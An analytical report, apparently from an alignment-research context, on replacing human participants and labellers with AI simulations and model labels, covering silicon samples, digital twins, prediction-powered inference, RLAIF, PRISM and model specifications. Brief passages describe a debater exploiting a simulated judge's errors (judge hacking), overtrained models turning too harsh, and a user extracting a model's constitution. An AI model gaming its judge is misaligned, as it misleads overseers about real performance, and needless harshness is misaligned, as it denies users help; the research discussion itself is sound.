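Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, gave GPT-3 a short first-person backstory for each respondent to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. Each backstory stated up to ten facts about the respondent, including race, age, ideology, party and church attendance. They then recorded which candidate's name the model was more likely to add to a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". They called the simulated respondents a silicon sample.

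| Election | Republican share, respondents | Republican share, silicon sample | Individual votes that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% |

The shares are fairly close, but the silicon sample gets the direction of the change from 2016 to 2020 wrong. Republican support fell by 6.5 points among respondents and rose by 4 in the simulation. The test was hard because GPT-3's training data ended in 2019 and the 2020 backstories lacked two of the ten facts. But alignment researchers would face the same difficulty, because they usually want to know how judgments change under a new condition.

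Much of the individual agreement probably comes from knowing the person's party. The model matched 97% of strong partisans' votes in all three elections. Among independents who leaned towards neither party, it matched 59%, 62% and 53%, little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues note that political scientists also find this group hard to predict, and they do not claim that a silicon sample matches individuals.

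Later results on averages are mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a method that, across 57 surveys of personal-care products, ranked products by purchase intent about 90% as reliably as people's own repeated answers did. It also cites a test on a European survey where the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was only 0.52, even though researchers told the model which country each person lived in.

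### Individual answers

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate specific individuals. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, completed a personality questionnaire, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments. They repeated these measures two weeks later, because people's answers vary and their own consistency is a realistic standard for judging a simulation. The current version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5, while the original used GPT-4o.

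| How the answer was predicted | Accuracy on General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic prompt | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

The demographic prompt barely beat giving everyone the most common answer. Using interviews and survey answers together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic prompt and people's consistency with their own earlier answers. Some of this improvement is retrieval, since the interviews contain the answers to about one in ten scored questions and give a basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. In the economic games, where people chose how to split or invest real money, no prompted simulation did better than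 predicting the average choice for everyone.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built digital twins of people who had already answered more than 500 questions, then ran 19 studies on both the people and their twins. The 164 outcomes, many of them new, included willingness to share a news article and views on hiring by algorithm.

The twins' answers had an average accuracy of 74.8%, where 100% means the twin and the person gave the same answer and 0% means their answers were at opposite ends of the scale. That was only slightly more than the same model scored with a demographic prompt (74.6%) or with no information about the person (73.4%). Random answers scored 62.9%. The average correlation between twins and people was 0.20. The twins' mean answer missed the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations on average, so asking eight to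 ten random people would have estimated the mean about as well.

The two studies differ mainly in their questions. A two-hour interview about someone's life is likely to touch on the facts and settled attitudes that the General Social Survey covers. It reveals much less about how the person will react to material they have never seen, as participants in a debate study must. The choice of model may also matter, but Peng and colleagues, who mainly used GPT-4.1, did not get better results with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

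Conventional statistics can also predict people's answers when some human answers to the same questions exist. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), standard machine-learning models trained on survey data predicted individual respondents' answers better than samples from any of four language models did. Park and colleagues found that, for the sample as a whole, the public 2022 General Social Survey was closer to their participants' answers than their best prompted simulation was. Matching the participants would have required moving 7.1% of the survey's answers to another option, compared with 10.6% of the simulation's. Alignment researchers rarely have an old survey on the same question, so they mostly can't use this alternative for new AI systems.

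### Spread, stereotypes and choice of set-up

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Park and colleagues found that answers had 70% of the human standard deviation when the model was prompted with demographics, and 87% when it was prompted with interviews and survey answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) isolates one cause of this reduced variation. A model asked the same question 200 times gave the same answer every time, but when asked to describe the distribution, it correctly put 70% on one answer and 30% on the other. Researchers who only need group figures can ask for the distribution instead, but this doesn't produce individual participants.

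When simulated answers vary, they often follow stereotypes. Digital twins' answers differed from those of demographic prompts by 13% of the scale on average, and from those of the people they simulated by 25%, even though the twins were based on those people's answers to 500 questions. In the study by Park and colleagues, attitudes correlated with political ideology at 0.57 in the demographic simulation and 0.26 among the participants, so simulated liberals and conservatives were much more predictable than real ones. Adding interviews and survey answers to the simulation reduced the correlation to 0.38. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

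In a study of oversight, these errors could hide the most important result. If a debating tactic misleads one judge in five and the simulated judges all reason like the other four, the tactic will look harmless.

Results also depend on how researchers set up the simulation. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four choices: the model, its temperature (how random its answers are) or reasoning effort, how much demographic detail the prompt contains, and how the model answers on a scale. With three options for each, a researcher could produce 81 versions of one study and report whichever suits them. The differences can be large. For example, the demographic simulations of Park's participants had 94% of the human spread with GPT-4o but 70% with Opus 5.5. Preregistration would prevent such selective reporting, but researchers still wouldn't know which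 set-up is right.

### Treatment effects

Most studies of oversight are experiments that test, for example, whether people judge better with debate than with consultancy. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative US samples, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate people's answers in each condition and used the difference between the conditions' averages as the predicted effect. These predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, at least as well as those of human forecasters. Accuracy also stayed high on studies still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so it was not simply due to memorized results.

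This is the best evidence for simulated participants, and it would help a laboratory decide which of many experiments to run first. But correlation does not measure scale, so predictions exactly five times too large would still correlate perfectly with the truth. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4's predictions in these experiments were too large. It also describes Cui and colleagues' replication of 156 psychology and management experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. The two maximums may come from different models. If a single model had both rates, a significant simulated result would be almost no evidence that people would show the effect.

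Park and colleagues found the same inflation in their five experiments. Simulations based on demographics overstated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and those based on interviews and survey answers by 4.9, although the effects in the interview simulations correlated with the human effects at 0.92. A little over a third of the inflation in the interview simulations arose because their responses varied less than the human ones. Effect sizes are expressed in standard deviations, so a smaller standard deviation makes the same difference look larger.

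When researchers use a simulation to choose a sample size, an inflated effect makes the sample too small, because the number of people needed is proportional to 1/*d*², where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. Detecting a true effect of 0.2 with 80% probability takes about 390 people per group. If the simulation inflates the effect 4.9 times, the same calculation gives about 16 per group, and a study of that size would detect the true effect less than 10% of the time.

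Researchers cannot judge how accurately a simulation estimates treatment effects by how realistic its answers look. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) measured both accuracy and realism in the same simulations, and found that language models that matched conventional supervised models on realism made errors about twice as large on treatment effects.

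### A model trained on psychology experiments

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments, including gambling, memory and learning tasks. They wrote out the experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and held back a tenth of the participants for testing.

The measure is the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without fine-tuning 0.58, and specialised cognitive models 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur also improved on Llama in tasks outside its training data. In a gambling task with a third option added, the typical probability rose from 54% with Llama to 66% with Centaur. In a test of logical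 reasoning, a subject missing from the training data, it rose only from 15% to 19%.

In most of these tests, Centaur saw the person's earlier choices before predicting the next one. A simulated participant must instead build on its own earlier choices, so errors can accumulate. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur this way in three tasks and found that its behaviour resembled the range of human behaviour.

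Critics question whether Centaur responds to the task at all. *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* tested it with the instructions removed, with all context removed, and with misleading instructions. Any of these changes should make it impossible for Centaur to behave like a person who had read the real instructions. According to Neuroscience News, Centaur ignored an instruction to "Choose Option A" and kept giving the answers its training favoured. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times to be considerably different from people's.

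*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects on more theoretical grounds that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought. A laboratory that only wants forecasts can accept that, but it can't use a model that ignores instructions, because the treatment in an alignment experiment is usually a change in the text that participants read. Centaur also did worse than GPT-4.1 as the basis for digital twins, though Peng and colleagues say this may be due to their formatting or to the older Llama model that Centaur is built on.

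*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) shows a more promising use of simulated participants. AI agents ran fifty experiments on Centaur with 25 simulated participants each, built theories from the results, and then tested the theories on ten human experiments that the agents had not used. The paper concludes that theories developed this way can generalise to people. The run took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. This use requires less of the simulation than replacing participants does, because theories from a bad simulation would fail the human test.

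### Correcting simulated answers with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference keeps people in the study but makes each of them count for more. Researchers run the study on a small human sample, simulate those same people, and simulate a much larger sample from the same population. They then estimate the average human answer as

estimate = mean simulated answer in the large sample + mean (human answer − simulated answer) in the human sample

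For example, suppose 80% of 10,000 simulated readers side with the honest debater. Among 200 real readers, 55% do, compared with 78% of the simulations of those same 200. The corrected estimate is 80 + (55 − 78) = 57%. The correction removes the simulation's average bias, whatever caused it.

The precision of the estimate still depends on the human sample. Researchers can multiply the simulated answers by a weight *λ* to limit their influence when they predict human answers poorly. With unlimited simulated answers, the variance of the estimate is Var(*Y* − *λF*)/*n*, where *Y* is the human answer, *F* is the simulated answer for the same person, and *n* is the number of people. The best weight, Cov(*Y*, *F*)/Var(*F*), reduces the variance to (1 − *ρ*²)Var(*Y*)/*n*, where *ρ* is the correlation between *Y* and *F*. This multiplies the effective human sample size by 1/(1 − *ρ*²).

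| *ρ* | Growth in effective sample | People needed for the precision of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 384 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 300 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 144 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 76 |

With the digital twins' average correlation of 0.20, a researcher could drop 16 of 400 readers and save $72 at the $4.50 per reader that Liu and colleagues paid in their detective study. Each twin required about 145 minutes of questions, nearly ten times as long as reading a debate, so the saving would never cover the cost of building twins for one study. Park and colleagues, who paid $60 for the interview and first round of measures, recommend such data for simulations that will serve many purposes. In the debate study by Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o judged the same claims as people. The results imply a *ρ* of about 0.24 for whether a verdict was right, which is equivalent to having 6% more participants.

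The weight given to simulated answers matters when *ρ* is low. If real and simulated answers have equal spread and *ρ* is 0.2, the best weight is 0.2. Using the simulated answers at full weight would raise the variance of the estimate by 60% compared with using the real answers alone, so 400 people would give only the precision of 250.

The 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues report measures how well a model predicts average effects across experiments, whereas *ρ* measures how well it predicts individual answers within a study. A model could predict every average perfectly while giving all the participants in a condition the same answer. *ρ* within each condition would then be zero, and the researchers would need as many participants as they would without the model. Someone who put 0.85 into the formula would expect a 3.6-fold gain and might recruit 111 people where they needed 400. If *ρ* were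 0.2, those 111 would give only as much precision as 116 people without the model.

High agreement can mislead in the same way. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model judge, corrected with human labels, could measure another model's accuracy with fewer labels than checking random answers directly. The method saved labels for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on a text benchmark and for none on a benchmark with images. In one pair, the judge was right 84% of the time but would have needed four times as many labels as direct checking. The model it was judging was right about 81% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate while providing no information. Choi and colleagues used a different correction from the one above. With the best weight, a useless simulation would get a weight of zero and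 do no harm, except for the error from estimating that weight with few labels.

Researchers cannot look up *ρ* before a study. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) notes that a model may capture how people differ on the price of an oat-milk latte but miss how they differ on a ban on gas stoves, and that researchers cannot tell which from the model's answers alone. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) finds no minimum human sample size that works for every study. A pilot with human participants is the obvious way to estimate *ρ*, but a pilot large enough to estimate it well may amount to much of the full study.

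### New AI systems and optimised arguments

The correction works only if the human sample faces the same conditions as the simulated one. Researchers who skip the human sample assume that a simulation validated in one setting will have similarly small errors in another. Hullman and colleagues argue that no amount of such partial evidence can rule out systematic bias. They accept such evidence for exploratory research, where people will later test whatever the simulation suggests, but not for confirming a result.

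The assumption is harder to defend for alignment studies because their conditions are new. Peng and colleagues tested whether digital twins show the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic published experiment, which had probably appeared in the model's training data, but none in a newly designed one. A model's training data cannot include many human reactions to an AI system released last month.

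The twins' answers were also biased in favor of technology. They were more accepting of algorithmic hiring than the answers of the people the twins represented, and they described targeted advertising as less intrusive. A laboratory using similar simulations to test whether people trust an AI adviser too much would need to measure this bias first, since it could easily be mistaken for excessive trust.

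Debate adds another difficulty, because judges are supposed to change their minds. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared models with matched human participants in controlled discussions. Some models' final positions differed significantly from the humans', and fidelity fell steadily as the models' starting positions moved further from the humans'. In a simulation of a long debate, each new position depends on the simulated previous one, so small early errors could make later steps less faithful.

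Training against the simulated judge makes its errors larger than ordinary validation would suggest. Suppose the effect of an argument on people varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the simulated judge adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. On random arguments, the errors average zero and the judge's scores correlate with the human effects at 0.71, so a validation study would look good. If a debater then picks the best of 1,000 arguments by the judge's score, the winner will score about 4.6 on average, of which 2.3 is real persuasion and 2.3 is error. Human data on arguments from before the selection would not correct this, because the judge's errors on those arguments average zero. Real training can produce larger errors than this example, which leaves out the systematic errors that judge hacking exploits.

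Researchers can still base a simulation of a new system on human data. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) tests AI interviewers on simulated participants. It bases three settings on published interview studies, creates 30 participants for each, and sets six behavioural traits to match how real people described themselves in surveys. This gives the simulated group a realistic mix of people, but it doesn't show whether each one reacts to a new interviewer as a person would.

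### Whether better models will close the gap

There are good reasons to expect simulations to improve. Opus 5.5 was 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o on the General Social Survey with each kind of prompt Park and colleagues used. Their fine-tuned model, with only 27 billion parameters, did better still. Across eight known distortions, it closed a median of 69% of the gap between demographic simulations and people. Jacy Anthis, who studies such simulations, said that one more year of work could bring substantial improvements (Stanford University, 2025).

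But the same comparison shows that a more capable model can be worse in some respects. Interview simulations with Opus 5.5 overstated treatment effects by a median factor of 5.2, compared with 3.3 for GPT-4o, and had 84% of the human spread, compared with 93% for GPT-4o. Richer prompts and fine-tuning did not make simulated choices in economic games more like human ones. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), which used GPT-5.4, found that the results of both its methods still differed meaningfully from the human sample.

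Even if a future model's simulated participants match real ones, researchers will need new human data to confirm this. Showing that a simulated rate is within five percentage points of the human rate in a single condition takes about 385 people, nearly as many as the whole detective study, so a laboratory with one question might as well ask people directly.

Simulation helps more when a laboratory has thousands of variants of a debate and wants to know the average effect. It could simulate all of them, test a random 30 on people, and apply the correction across variants instead of individuals. If the correlation across experiments were 0.85, the 30 human tests would be about as informative as 108 without simulation, though noise in each small test would reduce that gain. The result would hold for the average of those variants, not for any particular one.

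## Preference labels from people and from models

Unlike simulated participants, models that label training data don't have to copy people's mistakes. Developers have used model labels since at least 2022, so there is some evidence on which parts of labeling still need people.

### How choices become rewards

The most common way to fit a reward model to labellers' choices, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is based on the Bradley–Terry model. Each response gets a single number, r, and the choice between responses A and B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

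P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression on reward differences. Adding 10 to every reward would leave the probabilities unchanged, so rewards can rank responses but don't show whether any of them is good.

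Suppose four people compare a blunt answer with a gentle one, and three prefer the blunt one. The best-fitting reward model predicts a 75% chance that the blunt answer is preferred, which requires a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, between the two answers' rewards.

When training the language model on these rewards, the developer usually penalises it for drifting too far from the original model. If the original wrote both answers equally often and the penalty has strength β, the best policy favours the blunt answer by odds of 3^(1/β) to 1. At β = 1, the model gives the blunt answer 75% of the time, the same as the share of labellers who chose it. At β = 0.25, the odds are 81 to 1 and the gentle answer nearly disappears, although a quarter of the labellers chose it. The review *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this preference collapse.

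### Principles in place of labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) replaced human labels about harm with a short list of written principles. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful responses, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. They then had the model repeatedly criticise its answer in light of a principle and rewrite it, and they fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers.

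The fine-tuned model next wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model chose between them using a principle picked at random from a set of 16. The reward model learned from 182,831 of these choices about harm and 135,296 human choices about helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for both harm and helpfulness.

That comparison was somewhat unfair to the human labels. The crowdworkers who produced them had been told to consider only harm, which probably rewarded evasive answers. For the new test, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an equally harmless but evasive one. The older assistant therefore lost points for behaviour that its labels had encouraged.

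The same episode shows why written principles speed up research. When researchers change their minds about what they want, they can rewrite a sentence and have a model relabel everything. Collecting 182,831 human choices at one minute each would take about 3,000 hours. At the $18 an hour that Liu and colleagues paid in their detective study, that would cost only about $55,000, so the larger benefit is not having to organise another round of collection. Bai and colleagues give faster iteration as one of their reasons for developing the method.

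Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of label more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained some versions of a small Google model, PaLM 2 XS, on human labels and others on labels from the larger PaLM 2 L. They gave the labelling model each pair of responses in both orders and averaged the results to reduce its bias towards one position. Human evaluators then judged the trained models and a baseline without this training.

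| Human evaluation | Trained on human labels | Trained on model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (baseline: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The difference was statistically significant for harmless replies but not for summaries or helpful replies. Lee and colleagues estimated that model labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Summaries still beat the baseline 68% of the time when the labelling model was no larger than the model being trained.

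They also tried dropping the reward model and having the labelling model score each response during training, which raised the 68% to 74%. A reward model learns from responses written before training and becomes less reliable as the language model's responses change. A labelling model can score the new responses immediately, but getting human judgments of them would take another round of labelling.

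These experiments used models now several generations old, but developers still use human labels. Anthropic says in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data, synthetic data and chats that users report through feedback buttons. The summary does not separate human preferences from model preferences, so the proportion of each is unknown.

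Training has meanwhile come to rely more on written principles. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude itself uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. *Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that combining the two seems to work best. If so, a few pages of text now influence the model in ways that used to require many thousands of separate choices, so it matters more who writes those pages.

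### How often labellers agree

Labellers often disagree, so a model can't be expected to match every one of them. Lee and colleagues report that their labelling model matched human choices between summaries 78% of the time, while two people agree an estimated 73–77% of the time. But they measured the model only on pairs where the person had been highly confident, which are probably easier. The human figure covers the whole dataset, so the model's apparent advantage may come from how its pairs were selected. The best agreement between model and human choices was 69% on helpfulness and 72% on harm.

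Later studies compare people and models on the same items. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a model judged whether a chatbot's response broke a stated rule. The model agreed with a person 86.7% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two people and GPT-4.1 rated how far a response endorsed limiting a right, using a five-point scale. The two people gave exactly the same rating only 56% of the time, while GPT-4.1 matched one of them 80% of the time and the other 62%.

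A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without resembling any person, just by always picking the more popular response. Suppose a share *q* of people prefer the more popular of two responses. Two people picked at random agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². The model agrees with a random person with probability *q*, which is higher unless people are unanimous or evenly split. At *q* = 0.85, two people agree about 75% of the time, while the model agrees with a random person 85% of the time.

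This matters most for subjective judgments. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of people agreed on which argument was more persuasive only 56% of the time. The researchers left out one person at a time and compared how often that person and the model agreed with everyone else. The model agreed at least as often in 84.1% of comparisons. When people disagree this much, a model that had learned only the popular choice would also do well on this test.

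Researchers often compare the model with a majority vote, which makes the human figure look even worse. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns that a vote removes some individual noise, so agreement with it isn't comparable to agreement between two people. The same caution applies to *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), which measures agreement with Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). Pairs of experts averaged 0.724, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.591 against the experts' majority vote. The paper describes this as 82% of the human ceiling, but the best possible score against a majority vote is higher than 0.724.

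### Whose preferences

Labellers disagree partly out of carelessness, which more labels can average out, and partly because they want different things. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to find out how large those differences in preference are. Participants described themselves and their values, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. In each conversation, they wrote an opening message, rated replies from up to four models and continued with the model they liked best. For two-thirds of the conversations, the researchers asked for a topic that was controversial or close to the participant's values.

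Participants mostly agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, giving these qualities average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed on whether a model should reflect their values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

The ranking of the models depended on who was asked. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, one version of Llama fell seven in Asia, and Mistral rose seven in Africa. The ranking also depended on the topic, with Claude 2 doing well in unguided conversations and poorly in controversial ones. Some of the regional differences may be due to chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings. The sample consisted of English-speaking online workers, so it may understate the differences between countries.

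No model was most people's favourite. Among Americans, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being someone's favourite of the four they saw, compared with the 25% expected if all models were equally good.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated a developer who lets a group of 100 people choose one model for everybody. In the US data, all-white groups tended to choose models that the whole population liked at least as much as those chosen by representative groups. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would therefore have preferred an all-white group, even though its choice left non-white people worse off.

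Majority labels can hide the same problem. Suppose that on a certain type of question, 80 of 100 labellers always prefer a direct answer and the other 20 always prefer a cautious one. A labelling model that always chooses the direct answer matches every majority label and 80% of individual labels. Both figures are high, but the model never matches the labels of the other 20 people. The developer can detect this only by recording who gave each label and checking the groups separately.

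Making people choose one answer can hide their support for others. If 80% of people find one answer acceptable and 70% find another acceptable, recording only the winner doesn't show how many supported the other. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) found that majority votes discarded answers that most people supported. Labels also reveal only preferences among the responses offered. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that models tend to produce similar responses to the same prompt, so labellers rarely get to choose between different values. The study made the responses more varied and collected labels from at least ten people for each of 2,582 prompts.

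Most technical remedies for averaging need better human data. Training a separate reward model for each group requires enough labels from every group. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead fits several reward models without defining any groups, so that the share of models that rank a response higher matches the share of people who prefer it. In the earlier example, a quarter of the models would rank the gentle answer higher. But a developer needs to know the share of people who prefer each response, and a single label per pair isn't enough to measure it.

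Matching preferences is a disputed goal. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should align AI to people's aspirations and not their flaws, and favours a fixed minimum standard even where it rules out much of what people prefer. Such a standard would make developers less dependent on labellers, but someone would still have to set it.

### The remaining human work

Where developers have chosen to automate labelling, models produce most of the labels. People still choose the principles that guide those labels, and Bai and colleagues describe their own choice as "fairly ad hoc". Developers also have not clearly automated the check that model labels still reflect what people want. Bai's and Lee's groups both relied on human evaluators to show that model labels had worked. Public tests for reward models also depend largely on people. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026)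 lists several whose correct answers come from individual labellers, majority votes or counts of upvotes.

One argument that this check will soon be unnecessary is that a capable model has been trained on a great deal of what people have written about their likes and dislikes, and may already predict human preferences well enough to label without supervision. Larger models also agree with people more. In Lee's experiments, agreement on summaries rose from 62.7% for the smallest labelling model to 78.0% for the largest, and Bai and colleagues projected that models above their largest size would rival reward models trained on human labels. More recently, GPT-5.5 scored 0.591 on the design task, where GPT-5.4 had scored 0.48. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found that models were less certain about questions on which human annotators were more divided, which suggests that they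 can partly predict where people disagree.

This makes the view plausible for average preferences on familiar tasks, but it is less convincing for new tasks. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested judgments about advertising inside chatbot answers, a topic people have had little time to write about. A majority vote of eight models without task-specific training scored 47.9 and 50.4 on the two reported measures of agreement with people. A single small model trained on human preferences scored 50.5 and 55.8. The gap is modest, but adding more models to the vote did not close it, partly because they tended to make the same errors.

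Model labels can also be wrong in a consistent direction. In the drug discovery study, Gemini 3.1 Pro differed from the human majority on completeness in seven of 30 questions and was stricter in all seven. That much disagreement may be tolerable if the model is only used to grade a system. If the same model supplied the rewards, training would push towards longer and more exhaustive answers than people wanted. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) studies how to correct such bias by combining model labels with human ones, much as researchers can correct simulated answers with a human sample.

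Even when a model's scores are consistent, they need to be compared with people's. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes two small models whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of human raters.

A basic check takes little time. The human rights study used two graduate students and 100 responses. With a sample of that size, if the observed agreement is 80%, the true rate could easily be 72% or 88%, and two students' judgments are weak evidence of what the public thinks. Checking agreement with minority groups takes longer. To measure it within 10 percentage points for a group that makes up 5% of the population, a developer needs about 96 people from that group, or about 1,900 people recruited at random. PRISM collected data from 1,500 people in a month and cost about £16,000 in participants' pay. A developer could do this for every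 major model, but not after every change to a training run.

A check on one set of responses also does not stay valid indefinitely. Bai and colleagues found that overtrained models became too harsh, or added stock phrases of reassurance to most answers about harmful topics. Rewriting some of the principles seemed to help, but the researchers first had to look at what the training had produced.

### Expert data for capability training

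Capability research also depends on a large amount of paid human judgment. Mercor is one of several companies that recruit doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write and grade training material. Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Business Insider, put Mercor's workforce at more than 30,000 contractors in February 2026. They earned up to $100 an hour each, and more than $1.5 million a day in total.

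Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which relays The Information's account of a financial document. About 91% of revenue came from companies that build foundation models. About two-thirds, or roughly $410 million, went to contractors, enough to pay for about 4 million hours of work even at $100 an hour. In November 2026, investors valued the company at $20 billion. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve, though as Mercor's chief executive he has an obvious interest in saying so.

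Some of this spending pays for alignment work, but the published figures don't show how much. The examples given are mostly legal reasoning, medical analysis and complex code, where the aim is to make models more capable.

Some of this training needs fewer people because its rewards can be checked automatically. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes replacing subjective preferences with an external test. For example, a program can compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run the tests for a piece of code, and reward the model accordingly. A textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that where no such test exists, a model can score responses against written criteria. One expert can then write criteria that a model applies thousands of times.

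So far, Mercor's revenue has grown despite these methods. It might have grown faster without them, or Mercor may have taken customers from competitors such as Scale AI and Surge AI. Demand may also be shifting from grading answers to writing the problems, tests and criteria that make automatic grading possible. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, which designs simulated software environments where models can learn from whether they complete a task.

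Capability projects can spend heavily on experts without having to wait for them. A laboratory can buy problems in advance and use them to train several models. It can often collect human test scores in advance and reuse them too. In one of the biology tests for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compared the model with 57 specialists whom Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had been testing since 2018. Those scores remain useful because the task has stayed the same. But a developer can't find out whether people approve of a new model's answers until the model has written them and people have read them.

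## Consultations and decisions on model specifications

As developers train more on written principles, some of the human work moves from labelling responses to deciding what the principles should be.

### What a specification settles

A model specification sets out whose instructions a model follows, what it refuses, and how it should act when its instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI released the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the version of October 29, 2026, which has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users steer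 the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers.

As Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), few people would reject any of the values, and the values often conflict, so they determine little on their own. Much depends on the level of authority OpenAI gives each rule. Since September 2025, the levels from highest to lowest have been root, system, developer, user and guideline, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation. A user can explicitly override a user-level rule, and a guideline is a weak default that can be overridden without an explicit instruction.

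Moving a rule between levels can matter as much as rewording it. In September 2025, OpenAI added a principle that agents should control and disclose the side effects of their actions, for example by preferring reversible steps. In October 2026, it moved the principle from root level to user level. Mowshowitz regrets the move, although he mentions Claude Opus's assessment that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

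The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 relies less on rules than on a description of the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Askell and Carlsmith state in *Claude's constitution* that the document has final authority over Anthropic's other guidance. Askell wrote most of it and Carlsmith wrote significant parts, and many other people and several Claude models contributed. Willison (2026) recalls in *Claude's new constitution* that a user extracted the text from Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and that Askell confirmed it was used in training. So the public first read the principles after Anthropic had released a model trained on them.

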